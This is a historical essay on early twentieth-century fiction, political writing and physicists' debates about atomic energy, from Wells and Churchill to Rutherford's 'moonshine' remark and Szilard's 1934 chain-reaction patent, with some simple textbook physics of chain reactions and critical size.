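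The world government that Wells imagined has not arrived. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Wells had already lost confidence in his ending by 1921. In a preface that year, he compared the novel's conference with the real League of Nations, "a poor little League", and suggested that the disaster of the First World War had perhaps not been vast or swift enough.

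The ending also partly followed a literary convention. Novelists such as Jack London, Frank Stockton and Roy Norton had already written about superweapons. According to *The 19th-century origins of nuclear deterrence* (Fraser, 2020), such stories promised world peace through a breakthrough that gave one nation complete dominance. Wells more realistically gave the weapon to both sides, but he still ended his story with peace.

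### Other inventors and two imaginary Cabinets

Wells was not the first writer to imagine a radium bomb. Farmelo mentions that the terrorists in Anatole France's satire *Penguin Island*, published five years before Wells read Soddy, make explosives from a gas that gives off radium. In November 1914 an American magazine began to serialise *The Man Who Rocked the Earth*, by the lawyer and mystery writer Arthur Train and the physicist Robert Wood, an authority on optics. In the story, an inventor who calls himself Pax wants to force the warring nations to make peace. To prove his power, he flies over the Atlas Mountains in North Africa and blasts a gap that lets the Mediterranean into the Sahara.

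Gizmodo's *The Lawyer and the Scientist Who Predicted the Atomic Bomb in 1915* rates this a better prediction than Wells's, because Train and Wood used uranium and released its energy instantaneously. That is generous, given that in the quoted passage a lavender ray from the flying machine sets off the explosion, lava pours out of the sky and a lemon tree lands on a fishing boat. But the deaths of the three fishermen aboard are realistic. They reach port apparently safe, and five days later they begin to suffer internal burns, their skin peels off and they die within the week. The fragments thrown out of Wells's bomb craters also scorch and blister, but Train and Wood added the delay between exposure and illness. The delay was a sound inference, since Pierre Curie had described delayed burns from radium in his Nobel lecture nine years earlier.

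The Czech writer Karel Čapek also wrote about an inventor's conscience in *Krakatit* (1924). The engineer Prokop discovers an explosive powder that radio waves can set off, and names it after the volcano Krakatoa. An arms firm holds him in comfortable captivity to get the recipe, but he refuses to reveal it. Meanwhile a former fellow student works out how to make the powder, and the factory where he makes it blows up. Like Holsten, Prokop finds that one person cannot suppress a discovery by keeping quiet about it.

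In two British works, the government learns of an inventor's discovery. *Wings over Europe*, a play by Robert Nichols and Maurice Browne that opened in New York in December 1928, takes place in the Cabinet room at 10 Downing Street. Francis Lightfoot, a young physicist and the prime minister's nephew, tells the ministers that he can control the energy of the atom and asks them to plan a better world with it. They think about war, industry and the value of money, and tell him to destroy his secret. When he threatens to destroy the country instead, one of them shoots him. They then learn that an international league of scientists has made the same discovery.

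Harold Nicolson had recently left the diplomatic service when he published *Public Faces* (1932), a comic novel set in an imaginary June 1939. Britain has secretly built atomic bombs and rocket aeroplanes using a mineral from an island in the Persian Gulf. The ministers worry about the mining concession, the wording of notes to foreign governments and their own careers, and fail to keep up with events. A bomb dropped in the Atlantic raises a wave that kills thousands on the American coast. The British government then uses its lead to demand general disarmament.

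Nicolson and the two playwrights were shrewd about how ministers behave, but they made believing in the weapon too easy. Their ministers have to believe in it because someone has already made it work. A real minister in 1932 would have had nothing to inspect and had to decide whether to take a scientist's word about a process that nobody could describe.

### Churchill's two essays

Winston Churchill claimed to have read all of Wells's books twice. In 1901, as a young member of parliament, he wrote Wells a long letter objecting to the idea that human nature would improve along with machinery, a worry he returned to for the rest of his life. In September 1924 he published *Shall We All Commit Suicide?* in *Nash's Pall Mall Magazine*. He asked whether "a bomb no bigger than an orange" might hold the force of a thousand tons of cordite, a military explosive, and "blast a township at a stroke"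 (Alkon 2016, *Winston Churchill and the Scientific Imagination*). He also imagined pilotless aircraft guided to their targets by radio. As a remedy, he proposed a stronger League of Nations. League officials reprinted the essay as a pamphlet in the United States, where more than 250,000 copies went out within two weeks (Freeman 2010, *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question*).

Historians explain the orange differently. Freeman calls the essay the first result of Churchill's friendship with Frederick Lindemann, professor of physics at Oxford. Ahmed reports in *Was HG Wells the first to think of the atom bomb?* that Farmelo traces the image to *The World Set Free*. Churchill did not mention atoms in the passage, and Farmelo wrote in HuffPost that Churchill did not explicitly discuss atomic energy until 1931. Still, the figures fit radioactive matter. A ball of uranium the size of an orange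 weighs about ten pounds. At Soddy's rate of 150 tons of dynamite to the pound, in print since 1920, it would equal 1,500 tons. The match may be a coincidence, but no chemical explosive of that size could have come close to that power.

Churchill's *Fifty Years Hence* appeared in the *Strand* magazine in December 1931. Farmelo establishes that Churchill worked from a draft by Lindemann, whom most leading academics considered good at summarising science but no expert on the nucleus. The physics was mostly sound. Churchill told his readers that if the hydrogen in a pound of water combined to form helium, it would drive a thousand-horsepower engine for a year. Modern values for the masses give about sixteen months. He added that electrons combining with hydrogen nuclei would yield 120 times more energy. That would mean the electrons and nuclei turned entirely into energy, which nobody has ever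 observed.

Churchill also wrote that scientists had no doubt the energy existed, but were still looking for "the match to set the bonfire alight", or perhaps the detonator for the dynamite. Farmelo identifies the match as the neutron, which Chadwick discovered about three months later. That reading gives Churchill too much credit, because he had no particular particle in mind, and the neutron provided no way to release the energy until physicists discovered fission.

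Much of Churchill's forecast was second-hand. In 1930 Lord Birkenhead, a Conservative politician, had put his name to *The World in 2030*, a ghost-written book of predictions. It uses the same images of a match, a bonfire and a detonator, and gives the energy in a pound of water as ten million horsepower-hours. Churchill's engine would use nearly nine million in a year. Both men also proposed to move Ireland into the Atlantic with the energy in 50,000 tons of water. J. B. S. Haldane, the biochemist who had written about the forces inside the atom in 1924, complained in turn that Birkenhead's phrases had seemed oddly familiar until he realised that "they were my own", according to *Lord Birkenhead's Book*, a May 1930 newspaper report on Papers Past.

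Birkenhead and Churchill were repeating the same calculation about hydrogen and helium. Aston's measurements had made the calculation possible, but it did not show how to start the reaction. A newspaper reader in 1931 might have taken the two men for independent witnesses and been more impressed than the evidence justified.

Churchill's contribution was mainly political. He warned that explosives and machines would become available on a scale that could "annihilate whole nations", and doubted that parliaments, already out of their depth in economics, could cope with this. He thought it would be better to halt material progress than to let people's own inventions master them, but he did not say how. He stayed interested in the subject, and in March 1933 he chaired a lecture by Lindemann on the neutron and the splitting of lithium. Yet in *Churchill's Bomb* Farmelo finds that Churchill, as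 prime minister, grasped the strategic importance of the atomic project only in 1943. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, Farmelo judges him a more effective nuclear visionary as a writer than as a politician.

### Did the stories help or harm the warning?

Physicists had described the amount of energy in atoms well, usually by comparing it with coal or ocean liners, but they rarely asked who would use it, against whom, and what the other side would do next. Wells did, and his answers influenced at least two scientists. One was Soddy, who gave his Aberdeen address less than two years after the novel appeared. The other was Szilard, who read the novel in 1932 and later said it had shown him "what the liberation of atomic energy on a large scale would mean". When he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, he wanted to keep the patent secret, and he said he understood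 the danger because he had read Wells.

It is harder to show that the fiction did damage. The early reviews do not show sceptics dismissing atomic bombs as something out of Wells, though they could easily have done so. In May 1914 Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* traced the idea to Soddy and praised Wells for presenting his bomb so definitely that it "almost convinces one it exists". When the European war began three months later, Wells's American publisher advertised the novel as a prophecy of that war instead. Farmelo finds that Wells did next to nothing over the following thirty years to persuade anyone that atomic energy mattered in war or peace. In the 1921 preface, Wells hardly mentioned the science.

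The extravagant promises about atomic energy probably damaged the warnings' credibility more than the predictions of bombs did. A reviewer in The Spectator (1930) responded to Birkenhead's plan for moving Ireland with a joke about Birkenhead's ingratitude to the country. The joke was understandable. The energy figure behind the plan was correct, but no sensible person could take the proposal seriously, and Birkenhead, a politician, could not say how anyone would release the energy. Wells and Churchill could not either, and for a physicist that was the only question that counted.

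## Why did leading physicists say it could not be done, and were they right?

In April 1914, three months after Wells's *The World Set Free* appeared, Ernest Rutherford discussed the novel in a lecture to the US National Academy of Sciences. Wells had imagined people controlling the rate of radioactive decay and using it to make bombs. According to Badash and colleagues, Rutherford replied that decay was spontaneous, that every attempt to alter its rate had failed, and that Wells's idea did "not at present seem at all promising".

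Rutherford went on answering the question of whether anyone would get useful energy out of atoms until he died in 1937. By then he was the world's leading nuclear physicist, and newspapers treated his opinion as close to final. He gave several reasons for his doubts over the years, some much better than others. Millikan, Einstein, Eddington and Bohr also doubted it would happen.

### Decay and the ancient planet

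The argument of 1914 was sound but limited. Experimenters had heated, cooled, compressed and chemically treated radioactive substances without changing their rate of decay. Rutherford's discovery of the nucleus explained why. In *The natural and artificial disintegration of the elements*, a lecture given in Philadelphia, Rutherford (1924) called the nucleus "a world of its own", hardly affected by the ordinary physical and chemical forces that people could control.

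But decay is only one way a nucleus can change. Rutherford had proved this himself in 1919, when he turned nitrogen into oxygen by bombarding it. After that, the failure to speed up radium's decay was weak evidence about how much energy other nuclear changes might release.

During the First World War he had sounded more like Soddy. At a public meeting in February 1916, three months after the Aberdeen address, he said that scientists would like to release the energy in a pound of matter, which he estimated was equal to that from a hundred million pounds of coal. He hoped that nobody would succeed until people had learned to live at peace.

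By January 1922 Rutherford was no longer worried, or said he was not. He told his old friend Arthur Smithells, a chemist, that he slept quite soundly and that Smithells need not be alarmed about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet".

A good argument supports this remark. Radioactive minerals have been emitting alpha particles, the same projectiles Rutherford used on nitrogen, into the surrounding rock for billions of years. If one disintegration could set off the next in any common material, the process would have started somewhere by now and spread. This is a strong reason to doubt that a laboratory accident could blow up the world, but a weak reason to doubt that someone could make a bomb, because lumps of nearly pure uranium-235 have never formed naturally.

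A chain reaction had already happened on Earth, although Rutherford had assumed that everyone would know if nature had ever released atomic energy in this way. In 1972 French scientists found the remains of one in a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon. About two billion years ago, uranium-235 was several times more plentiful in natural uranium than it is now, and ground water slowed the neutrons enough to keep the reaction going, on and off, for hundreds of thousands of years. It produced heat but no explosion.

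### Millikan and the bishop

In September 1927 the bishop of Ripon preached to scientists attending the annual meeting of the British Association. He said the world was going too fast, and humanity would benefit if physicists and chemists "suspended operations for ten years" and people used the time to improve how they treated one another. Badash and colleagues think he said it tongue in cheek. Some people supported him, but most scientists and newspapers answered that nobody could simply turn research off.

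If every country had obeyed the bishop, physicists would probably have discovered fission in the late 1940s, after the Second World War instead of just before it. But he could not have known that, and he could not make anyone obey. He was complaining about the pace of science in general, and nothing known in 1927 suggested that nuclear physics was the branch to stop.

Robert Millikan, who ran the California Institute of Technology, was the angriest of the scientists who replied. In articles from 1928 and 1930, he attacked humanists who pictured the scientist as a bad small boy, tinkering with the energy in atoms until he blew up the globe. He blamed the bishop for keeping such fears alive, but blamed Soddy more for starting them.

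Millikan based his case on Aston's measurements of atomic masses, which showed that only the heaviest elements, essentially the radioactive ones, would give out energy if they broke up. Those elements make up less than one per cent of all matter. He said the rest were already in "their state of maximum stability". Rutherford had told an interviewer much the same in 1923. According to the Evening Star's *The Power of the Atom* (1923), he thought that people might be able to harness uranium and thorium, but that the other elements had reached a final equilibrium.

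This argument was better than the one about the ancient planet, because it rested on measurement and applied to any apparatus anyone might build. No detonator could make a lump of iron explode. By 1928 physicists could show that Soddy was wrong to picture the whole earth as a storehouse of explosives.

Millikan's argument fails for both the lightest and the heaviest elements. Badash and colleagues point out that he ignored fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and that even one per cent of the minable crust is a great deal of material. Aston had already told the British Association in 1922 how much energy hydrogen would release in forming helium, and Rutherford repeated the point in Philadelphia two years later. Uranium makes up only a few parts in a million of the earth's crust, but it is more common than silver, and the Hiroshima bomb got its force from splitting less than a kilogram of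 it.

Millikan had refuted the claim that a scientist might blow up the planet. He then concluded that people were powerless to do "any titanic physical damage", which is a much broader claim and does not follow. Soddy's pound of explosive, with the force of 150 tons of dynamite, would do great damage without destroying the planet, and the scarcity of radioactive elements did not rule it out. Millikan supported the broader claim with theology, saying that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork".

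### What Rutherford said at Leicester

Rutherford made his best-known denial in September 1933, after sixteen months of excited newspaper stories about Cockcroft and Walton's splitting of lithium. The first appeared on 1 May 1932 in Reynolds's Illustrated News, a popular Sunday paper, which announced that the discovery might multiply the world's electrical power 160 times. According to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, the newspaper's reporter cornered Rutherford before the scientific account was published, and Rutherford gruffly agreed that the reporter's conclusions were "fairly correct".

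A lithium nucleus released about 16 million electron volts when it split, and a proton with 100,000 electron volts could split it. Somebody probably divided the first number by the second to get 160, but that ratio overstates the energy gain because it leaves out the energy spent on all the protons that missed. Other newspapers reported the story with alarm and paid less attention to the numbers. The Daily Mirror wrote, "Let it be split so long as it does not explode".

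On 11 September 1933 Rutherford opened a discussion of transmutation at the British Association's meeting in Leicester with a long review of the work since 1907. Newspapers around the world picked out a few sentences near the end in which he called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine", but by the next morning their versions of what he had said already differed. Campbell, in *Quotes By and About Rutherford*, warns that Rutherford's sayings "alter with time and country".

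Several versions of the speech survive. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, quotes the London Times at some length, and Badash and colleagues quote the New York Times. Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes* gives a third wording and credits it to both the London Times and the New York Herald Tribune. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) printed a short cable under the heading "A theory exploded". Nature summarised the speech in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), signed A. F. *Ernest Rutherford*, an online quotation collection, includes a version from a Canadian newspaper.

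| Report | Words used | Limit on the denial |
|---|---|---|
| London Times, 12 September | "we could not expect to obtain energy in this way" | This method |
| New York Times, 12 September | "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" | Present means and knowledge |
| New York Herald Tribune, 12 September | "a very poor kind of thing" | None |
| Otago Daily Times, 13 September | "proved to be moonshine" | None |
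| Nature, 16 September | "the merest moonshine" | None |
| Calgary Daily Herald, 7 October | "there is no indication of it yet" | This method, and present knowledge |

The London and Calgary versions are probably closest to the speech. They are the fullest, present a connected argument about bombarding atoms with protons, and both contain the phrase "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". They may not be independent, since the Calgary paper's story came from its London bureau. Even so, reporters shortening a speech are more likely to drop a qualification than to invent one. The New Zealand cable reported that the atom could be split into at least eighty constituents, which looks like a garbled version of Rutherford's remark that chemists had found some eighty elements.

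So Rutherford almost certainly did limit his denial, at least at first, to the method he was describing, and he had a good argument against that method. But he sometimes spoke as if the argument covered every method. Even the London version includes the statement that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. *Lord Rutherford of Nelson, His 1908 Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (Jarlskog, 2008) quotes a still stronger statement from a 1933 talk, in which Rutherford said that scientists could not control atomic energy to any extent of commercial value, and "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so".

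Rutherford did not discuss weapons in any of these versions. He was talking about power, and a power source has to produce more energy than it uses, at a reasonable price. A weapon only has to release a great deal of energy quickly in the right place, and governments at war will pay almost anything for one. Proton beams could not release energy that way either, but a reader who took "moonshine" as an answer to Wells or Soddy was reading more into it than Rutherford had said.

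When the Associated Press asked American scientists what they thought, Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, agreed with Rutherford about the technical limits, as did the chemists Victor La Mer, also at Columbia, and Samuel Lind at Minnesota. H. H. Sheldon, who headed the physics department at New York University, did not believe "that the end of discovery of new and fundamental principles" had come. Ernest Lawrence, who was building ever larger particle accelerators at Berkeley, was not sure of success but called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". Leo Szilard recalled in *England 1933* that he was walking in London, thinking about Rutherford's remark, when he thought of the chain reaction.

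Sheldon turned out to be right, although his reasoning would have supported almost any hope. Lawrence made a specific proposal, but it was wrong.

### Six million to one

In a January 1936 lecture for the bicentenary of James Watt's birth, Rutherford explained that the difficulty was hitting the nucleus. A proton that splits a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electron volts, whether it arrives with 20,000 electron volts or a million. Faster protons split nuclei more often, but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus at all.

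Suppose that a share *p* of the protons hit, that each hit releases energy *Q*, and that each proton carries energy *E*. For every unit of energy in the beam, the experimenter gets back

*G* = *pQ*/*E*

units of nuclear energy. With million-volt protons, *Q*/*E* is 17 and *p* is 10⁻⁸, so *G* is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. The protons cost about six million times what they return. The beam's own energy turns to heat as the target stops it, so the apparatus was in effect an electric heater, and the lithium made it warmer by one part in six million. This ignores whatever the machine wasted in producing the beam.

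To break even, Lawrence would have needed one proton in 17 to hit, and nobody can aim at a nucleus. A proton passing through solid matter keeps knocking electrons out of atoms, losing a little energy each time, and it nearly always stops before it hits a nucleus squarely. Higher voltages give each proton more chances to hit, but it then takes more energy to accelerate. At ten million volts, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was hoping to reach with a new generator, more than half of the protons would have had to hit. Rutherford was right about accelerators, and nobody has got useful power by firing protons at lithium.

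The same calculation gives a very different result for neutrons. A neutron has no charge, so it does not lose energy to electrons, and in a large enough block of material nearly every neutron keeps moving until a nucleus absorbs it. That makes *p* close to one. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had also found that slow neutrons often cause reactions more readily than fast ones, so *E* can be close to zero. In theory, this makes *G* enormous.

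Making neutrons took a lot of energy, since nearly all the projectiles used to knock them out of nuclei missed too. In the same lecture, Rutherford said that the neutron "opens up new possibilities, if only a method could be found" to produce slow neutrons in quantity using little energy. For the moment, he added, the natural radioactive elements were the only known sources of energy from nuclei, and they gave far too little for industry.

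He had named the missing piece almost exactly. What he did not ask, at least in the passage that Badash and colleagues quote, was whether the reaction itself might make the neutrons. If each nucleus that splits leads on average to *k* more, then a single neutron from outside causes

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

splittings. When *k* is 0.99 the total is a hundred. When *k* reaches one there is no limit except the amount of material, and it no longer matters what the first neutron cost. As Europhysics News (2011) puts it in fewer words, the moonshine remark is true of a single reaction, and a chain reaction changes the case.

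If the physicist Rudolf Peierls remembered correctly more than forty years later, someone asked the Soviet theorist Lev Landau in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction. Landau replied that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that if anybody found a reaction that neutrons started and that released secondary neutrons, "one is all set". This is the best short answer known from before the discovery of fission, because it separates what physicists had shown to be hopeless from what they had not yet examined. Neither Landau nor anyone else knew then whether such a reaction existed.

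### Einstein, Eddington and Bohr

When Albert Einstein visited Pittsburgh in December 1934, a local paper ran the headline "Atom Energy Hope is Spiked by Einstein". Einstein was no better placed than other physicists to say how the energy in the atom could be released, and rather worse placed than those who bombarded nuclei in experiments. But newspaper readers had good reason to think he had settled the matter, since E = mc² was his equation.

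In 1920 Arthur Eddington said that the stars probably run on atomic energy and wondered whether people would use it to destroy themselves. In 1935 he wrote that its practical use could not be "more than a dream for idle moments". These views did not necessarily conflict, since no laboratory of the time could reproduce the conditions inside a star. Unlike most sceptics, Eddington also warned of the danger. He wrote that unlimited energy "means unlimited power for war and destruction", and he found the prospect ominous, however remote.

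Niels Bohr's doubts had the strongest basis in physics. In January 1936 he told the Royal Danish Academy that a neutron or charged particle entering a nucleus shares its energy with all the particles already there, as a ball does when it rolls into a shallow dish full of other balls, so no single particle is likely to fly off with much of it. He said that far more violent impacts than anyone could then produce might throw out several particles at once, or even cause "an explosion of the whole nucleus". But he did not think this would lead to useful energy. The more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, he said, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

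Bohr's picture of shared energy was sound, and Meitner and Frisch used a very similar one to explain fission three years later. But he wrongly supposed that only a violent collision could break up a heavy nucleus. A slow neutron is enough for uranium-235, and well over a year before Bohr spoke, Fermi's group had begun splitting uranium without realizing it. Bohr based his impression that the goal was receding on the reactions physicists understood, and they had not yet recognized fission in their results.

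Frédéric Joliot had taken the opposite view a month earlier, when he and Irène Curie received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He expected scientists to learn how to bring about explosive transmutations, "veritable chemical chain reactions". Like Soddy, he based this on the progress that science had already made. Joliot turned out to be right, but in early 1936 Bohr had the better argument.

The argument from accelerators still appeared in print in January 1939, the month Frisch detected the fragments of split uranium in Copenhagen. In a US government report on energy resources published that month, H. C. Dickinson of the National Bureau of Standards classed atomic energy as "possible, but unattainable practically", because accelerators were so inefficient.

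### Did Rutherford hide his fears?

The historian John Jenkin has proposed that Rutherford did not believe his own denials. In a passage that Backreaction quotes, he argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and adopted "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a dreadful new weapon.

Some evidence supports this. Rutherford had expressed the fear openly in 1916, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. He disliked modern warfare enough to call for an international ban on military aircraft. Around 1930 he told a senior defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country. His 1936 lecture shows he had thought about neutrons.

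But he gave that lecture in public, and *Nature* printed it. If he had wanted to hide the importance of neutrons, he would hardly have said there that they opened up new possibilities and then said what was missing. At Leicester too, according to *Atomic Transmutation*, he had predicted that the neutron would prove a very powerful weapon of research. His laboratory went on publishing its results. The denials also began in 1914, eighteen years before the discovery of the neutron, and in 1922 he said the same thing privately to a friend he had no reason to deceive.

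The simpler explanation is that Rutherford disliked speculation and believed what he said. Jarlskog quotes a description of him as a man who "kept his feet firmly on the ground", and he was just as impatient with grand conclusions drawn from quantum theory. He had calculated that bombardment would use more energy than it released, and he was tired of being asked about it. His remark to the official also fits this reading, since he could have thought something improbable and still mentioned it to someone responsible for defence. He may well have felt more uneasy than he let on, but the evidence does not support a policy of deception.

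### The good name of science

Rutherford and Millikan also had reason to play down atomic energy because they cared what the public thought of science. According to the Institute of Physics' *Nucleus to Neutrons* (2012), Rutherford understood early on that public opinion affected funding. Nobody organised publicity for his discovery of the nucleus in 1911, but by 1932 his laboratory was trying to manage the news. He had little respect for most reporters. One recalled in the Otago Daily Times' *Atom-Splitting* (1937) that he had got past Rutherford's "barrage" by sending a woman who had worked with him. Rutherford later told him that she, unlike most journalists, had known what she was talking about.

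Rutherford was also wary of looking like a crank. More than fifty years later, Soddy recalled telling him around 1901 that thorium was transmuting itself, and Rutherford begging him not to use the word because "they'll have our heads off as alchemists". Campbell thinks the gist may be right but doubts the exact words. In a 1937 book, Rutherford was still complaining about impostors who deceived financiers with recipes for making gold. Promises of limitless power from atoms must have sounded similar to him.

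Rutherford spoke at Leicester at a time of public fear about science. A few days earlier, according to *Scientists Confer*, the president of the British Association had assured the meeting that civilisation need not fear "the reign of the machine". With unemployment high and the memory of poison gas still fresh, a senior physicist had good reason to reassure people.

This probably affected how loudly the sceptics spoke and which questions they chose to answer. The effect is clearest in Millikan, who was defending science against its critics and picked the most absurd version of their fears to refute. The sceptics' arithmetic, however, was correct whatever their motives. And a laboratory that wanted money for a large machine could gain from talk of boundless energy. In January 1933 Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spoke hopefully about the generator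 his institute was building, which led to the headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force". Lawrence, who needed money for his accelerators, also did not rule out harnessing atomic energy.

In a November 1936 lecture on science and society, Rutherford complained of "loose and uninformed talk" about the dangers of unrestricted research, and said that if people misused a discovery, the fault lay with the community that let them. But he also proposed that the government set up a "Prevision Committee" to work out when a new discovery might do harm. He did not expect scientists to do this alone, because he doubted that even the most imaginative of them could, except in rare cases, foresee the ultimate effect of any discovery. His doubt was reasonable, and it applied equally to his own belief that nobody was ever likely to control atomic energy.

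## What did Szilard propose in 1934, and what did he get wrong?

Leo Szilard reached London in 1933 as a refugee from Berlin. He was 35, had published on thermodynamics and had designed a pump for liquid metals with Albert Einstein, but he had never worked in nuclear physics and was thinking of becoming a biologist. That autumn he thought of a way round Rutherford's objection. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would keep reacting without a beam. Nobody yet knew of such an element.

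### The traffic light

Szilard said the idea came to him as he crossed Southampton Row. Richard Rhodes opens his history of the bomb with the scene, placing it beside Russell Square on the morning of 12 September 1933. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, quotes the passage on his blog Restricted Data. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* places the scene at the other end of the street, on the corner of High Holborn, but says nobody knows the exact spot. Szilard told the story decades later. He thought it happened in August, September or October, and he mentioned a traffic light in one version but not in a shorter one.

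How much Szilard understood in 1933 matters more than the street corner. In *Leo Szilard*, Hargittai writes that he grasped both critical mass and the atomic bomb before he finished crossing the street. Szilard's own recollection is similar, but he gave it after Hiroshima. Hargittai also writes that Szilard was working at St Bartholomew's Hospital at the time, while Szilard, in *Biographical Data and List of Publications of Leo Szilard*, dates his start there to the summer of 1934. His patent drafts are better evidence, and the scheme in them is both cleverer and more muddled than the one in the story.

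In 1934 Szilard took the idea to Rutherford. He seems to have begun with a chain carried by charged particles, the version Rutherford could most easily refute. An alpha particle from a split lithium nucleus loses its energy to electrons just as a proton does, so the chain stops at the first link. Szilard later told Edward Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office. The story may be exaggerated, but Rutherford was right about the physics. In an undated draft specification from this period, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, Szilard himself wrote that protons and other positive particles could not form the links of a chain.

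Other physicists were more polite but no more interested. Patrick Blackett, who later won a Nobel Prize, told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia.

### Three kinds of chain

Szilard filed his first patent application in March 1934. He then moved the part about chain reactions into a separate application, filed on 28 June, and assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret. The Patent Office accepted the separate application in 1936 and published it in 1949 as GB630,726, *Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements*.

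Wellerstein goes through the published patent on Restricted Data and calls its details "kind of a confused mess". Szilard did not commit himself to the neutron. He claimed any particle with about the mass of a proton, or a multiple of it, and no positive charge. His main example needs a double neutron, a particle made of two neutrons stuck together:

carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron

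beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

The beryllium would absorb the neutron that the carbon gives off and emit a double neutron, which would go on to the next carbon nucleus. The carbon step would release about 5 million electron volts and the beryllium step would absorb 1.67 million, so each round would yield about 3.3 million, a sixtieth of what fission gives.

This chain cannot run because two neutrons do not stay bound to each other. Even if they did, the chain would not grow, because each round starts and ends with one particle. Any particle that leaked out or hit an impurity would end its line of reactions.

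Szilard also suggested a reaction that would multiply neutrons:

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + neutron + neutron

This reaction has the right pattern, with one neutron going in and two coming out. But it absorbs 1.67 million electron volts instead of releasing energy, so the incoming neutron needs more energy than that to cause it, and the two outgoing neutrons share what remains. After a step or two, the neutrons are too slow to cause another reaction. Wellerstein thinks the energy deficit should have been a hint that the scheme would not work.

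That is unfair to Szilard, because the figure of 1.67 million comes from modern masses. Gene Dannen, who has researched Szilard for many years, points out in the comments on Wellerstein's essay that the masses published in 1934 made the reaction look as though it would release energy. Szilard's draft supports Dannen. It cited the American physicist Kenneth Bainbridge's measurement of beryllium and argued that, if the measurement was correct, a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to break into lighter pieces, one of them a neutron. Since beryllium did not fall apart, Szilard supposed that something held it together until a neutron hit it. The main error was in the accepted mass of helium, the other product. An error of about two parts in ten thousand in that mass is enough to make a reaction that absorbs energy seem to release it.

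In the draft, Szilard described another kind of chain, in which neutrons alternate with gamma rays. One element captures a neutron and emits two gamma rays, each of which knocks a neutron out of a nucleus of another element. Each step is possible, but gamma rays nearly always lose their energy to electrons first, the same problem Rutherford had with protons.

| Chain | What carries it | Result |
|---|---|---|
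| Neutrons in beryllium | Ordinary neutrons | Absorbs energy, so it dies out |
| Carbon and beryllium | Single and double neutrons | Double neutrons do not hold together |
| Capture and release | Neutrons and gamma rays | Electrons absorb nearly all the gamma rays |
| Neutrons in uranium or thorium | Ordinary neutrons | Works in uranium-235, through fission |

### The passage about uranium

The last row of the table comes from a paragraph in the March 1934 application that is missing from the published patent. The paragraph describes "pure neutron chains", carried by ordinary neutrons alone. Szilard said they were possible only in a "metastable" element, one whose nuclei were heavy enough to release energy by breaking into parts. He named uranium and thorium as examples, because they give off alpha particles, and added that other elements might be metastable without showing it.

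Accounts differ on who took the paragraph out. Wellerstein, relying on the introduction to the patents in Szilard's collected works, thinks Szilard did. Dannen suspects the patent examiner, and says chains of ordinary neutrons still appear in the full specification Szilard filed in April 1935. Either way, Szilard was by then relying on a mistaken idea that he had avoided a year earlier. He wrote in the specification that he had reason to believe in heavier forms of the neutron, including one made of four neutrons, and that it was "essential" for two forms to take part in a chain.

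Wellerstein attributes Szilard's naming of uranium to coincidence. Szilard expected uranium to become radioactive and emit a neutron or two, and had no idea that it would split in half. Alpha emission also doesn't show that an element can sustain a chain reaction, since radium emits alpha particles and cannot sustain one. I would add that his energy condition was sound. A nucleus can drive a chain reaction only if breaking it up releases energy. Uranium meets that condition, but so do dozens of elements that are useless for the purpose.

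Elsewhere in the draft, Szilard gave uranium only minor uses. He proposed exposing a mixture of elements, including uranium, to neutrons to show that some of them become radioactive. He also suggested uranium as an alternative to lead in a metal sheet for making X-rays.

### The reactor and the explosion

Szilard's design was a fair sketch of a power reactor, but it lacked the most important part, a known fuel. An electrical discharge tube fires heavy hydrogen at a target in the middle of a hollow ball, and the collisions produce neutrons. These enter the wall of the ball, which holds the unknown reacting substance. Pumps drive water or mercury through pipes in the wall to carry off the heat, and a boiler supplies steam to a power plant. Escaping neutrons make another layer outside the ball radioactive.

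People who have studied the patent disagree about whether it also describes a bomb. Wellerstein's answer on Restricted Data is "definitely not a bomb, and not really a reactor". Dannen replied by quoting Szilard's statement that he could produce an explosion if the thickness of the material exceeded a critical value. Nearly the same statement appears in the draft, at the end of a short calculation.

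Let *s* be the density of neutrons at a distance *r* from the centre of the ball. When the reaction is just holding steady,

*D* d²(*rs*)/d*r*² + *A* *rs* = 0

with *D* = *aw*/3 and *A* = *w*/(*fa*). Here *a* is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, *w* is its speed, and *f* is the average number of collisions it takes to produce one new neutron. The *D* term stands for neutrons wandering outwards and the *A* term for new ones appearing. For a solid ball, *rs* follows a sine curve, and if the density falls to zero at the surface, the critical radius is

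*R* = π*a*√(*f*/3)

The speed cancels out. Szilard was more interested in a hollow ball, where the same equation gives a critical thickness for the wall. He wrote that a wall slightly thinner than this would multiply a very weak source in the middle a thousand times or more. He also saw that surrounding the ball with water or lead would reduce the thickness needed by scattering some neutrons back in, as a heavy jacket did in the bombs of 1945.

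Szilard's equation was good, but he had no values to put into it. With modern values for uranium-235, where *a* is about 3.6 centimetres and *f* is about 3, it gives a radius of about 11 centimetres and a mass of a little over 100 kilograms, twice the true figure. Frisch and Peierls's 1940 estimate was much less accurate because they had to guess how readily uranium-235 captures neutrons.

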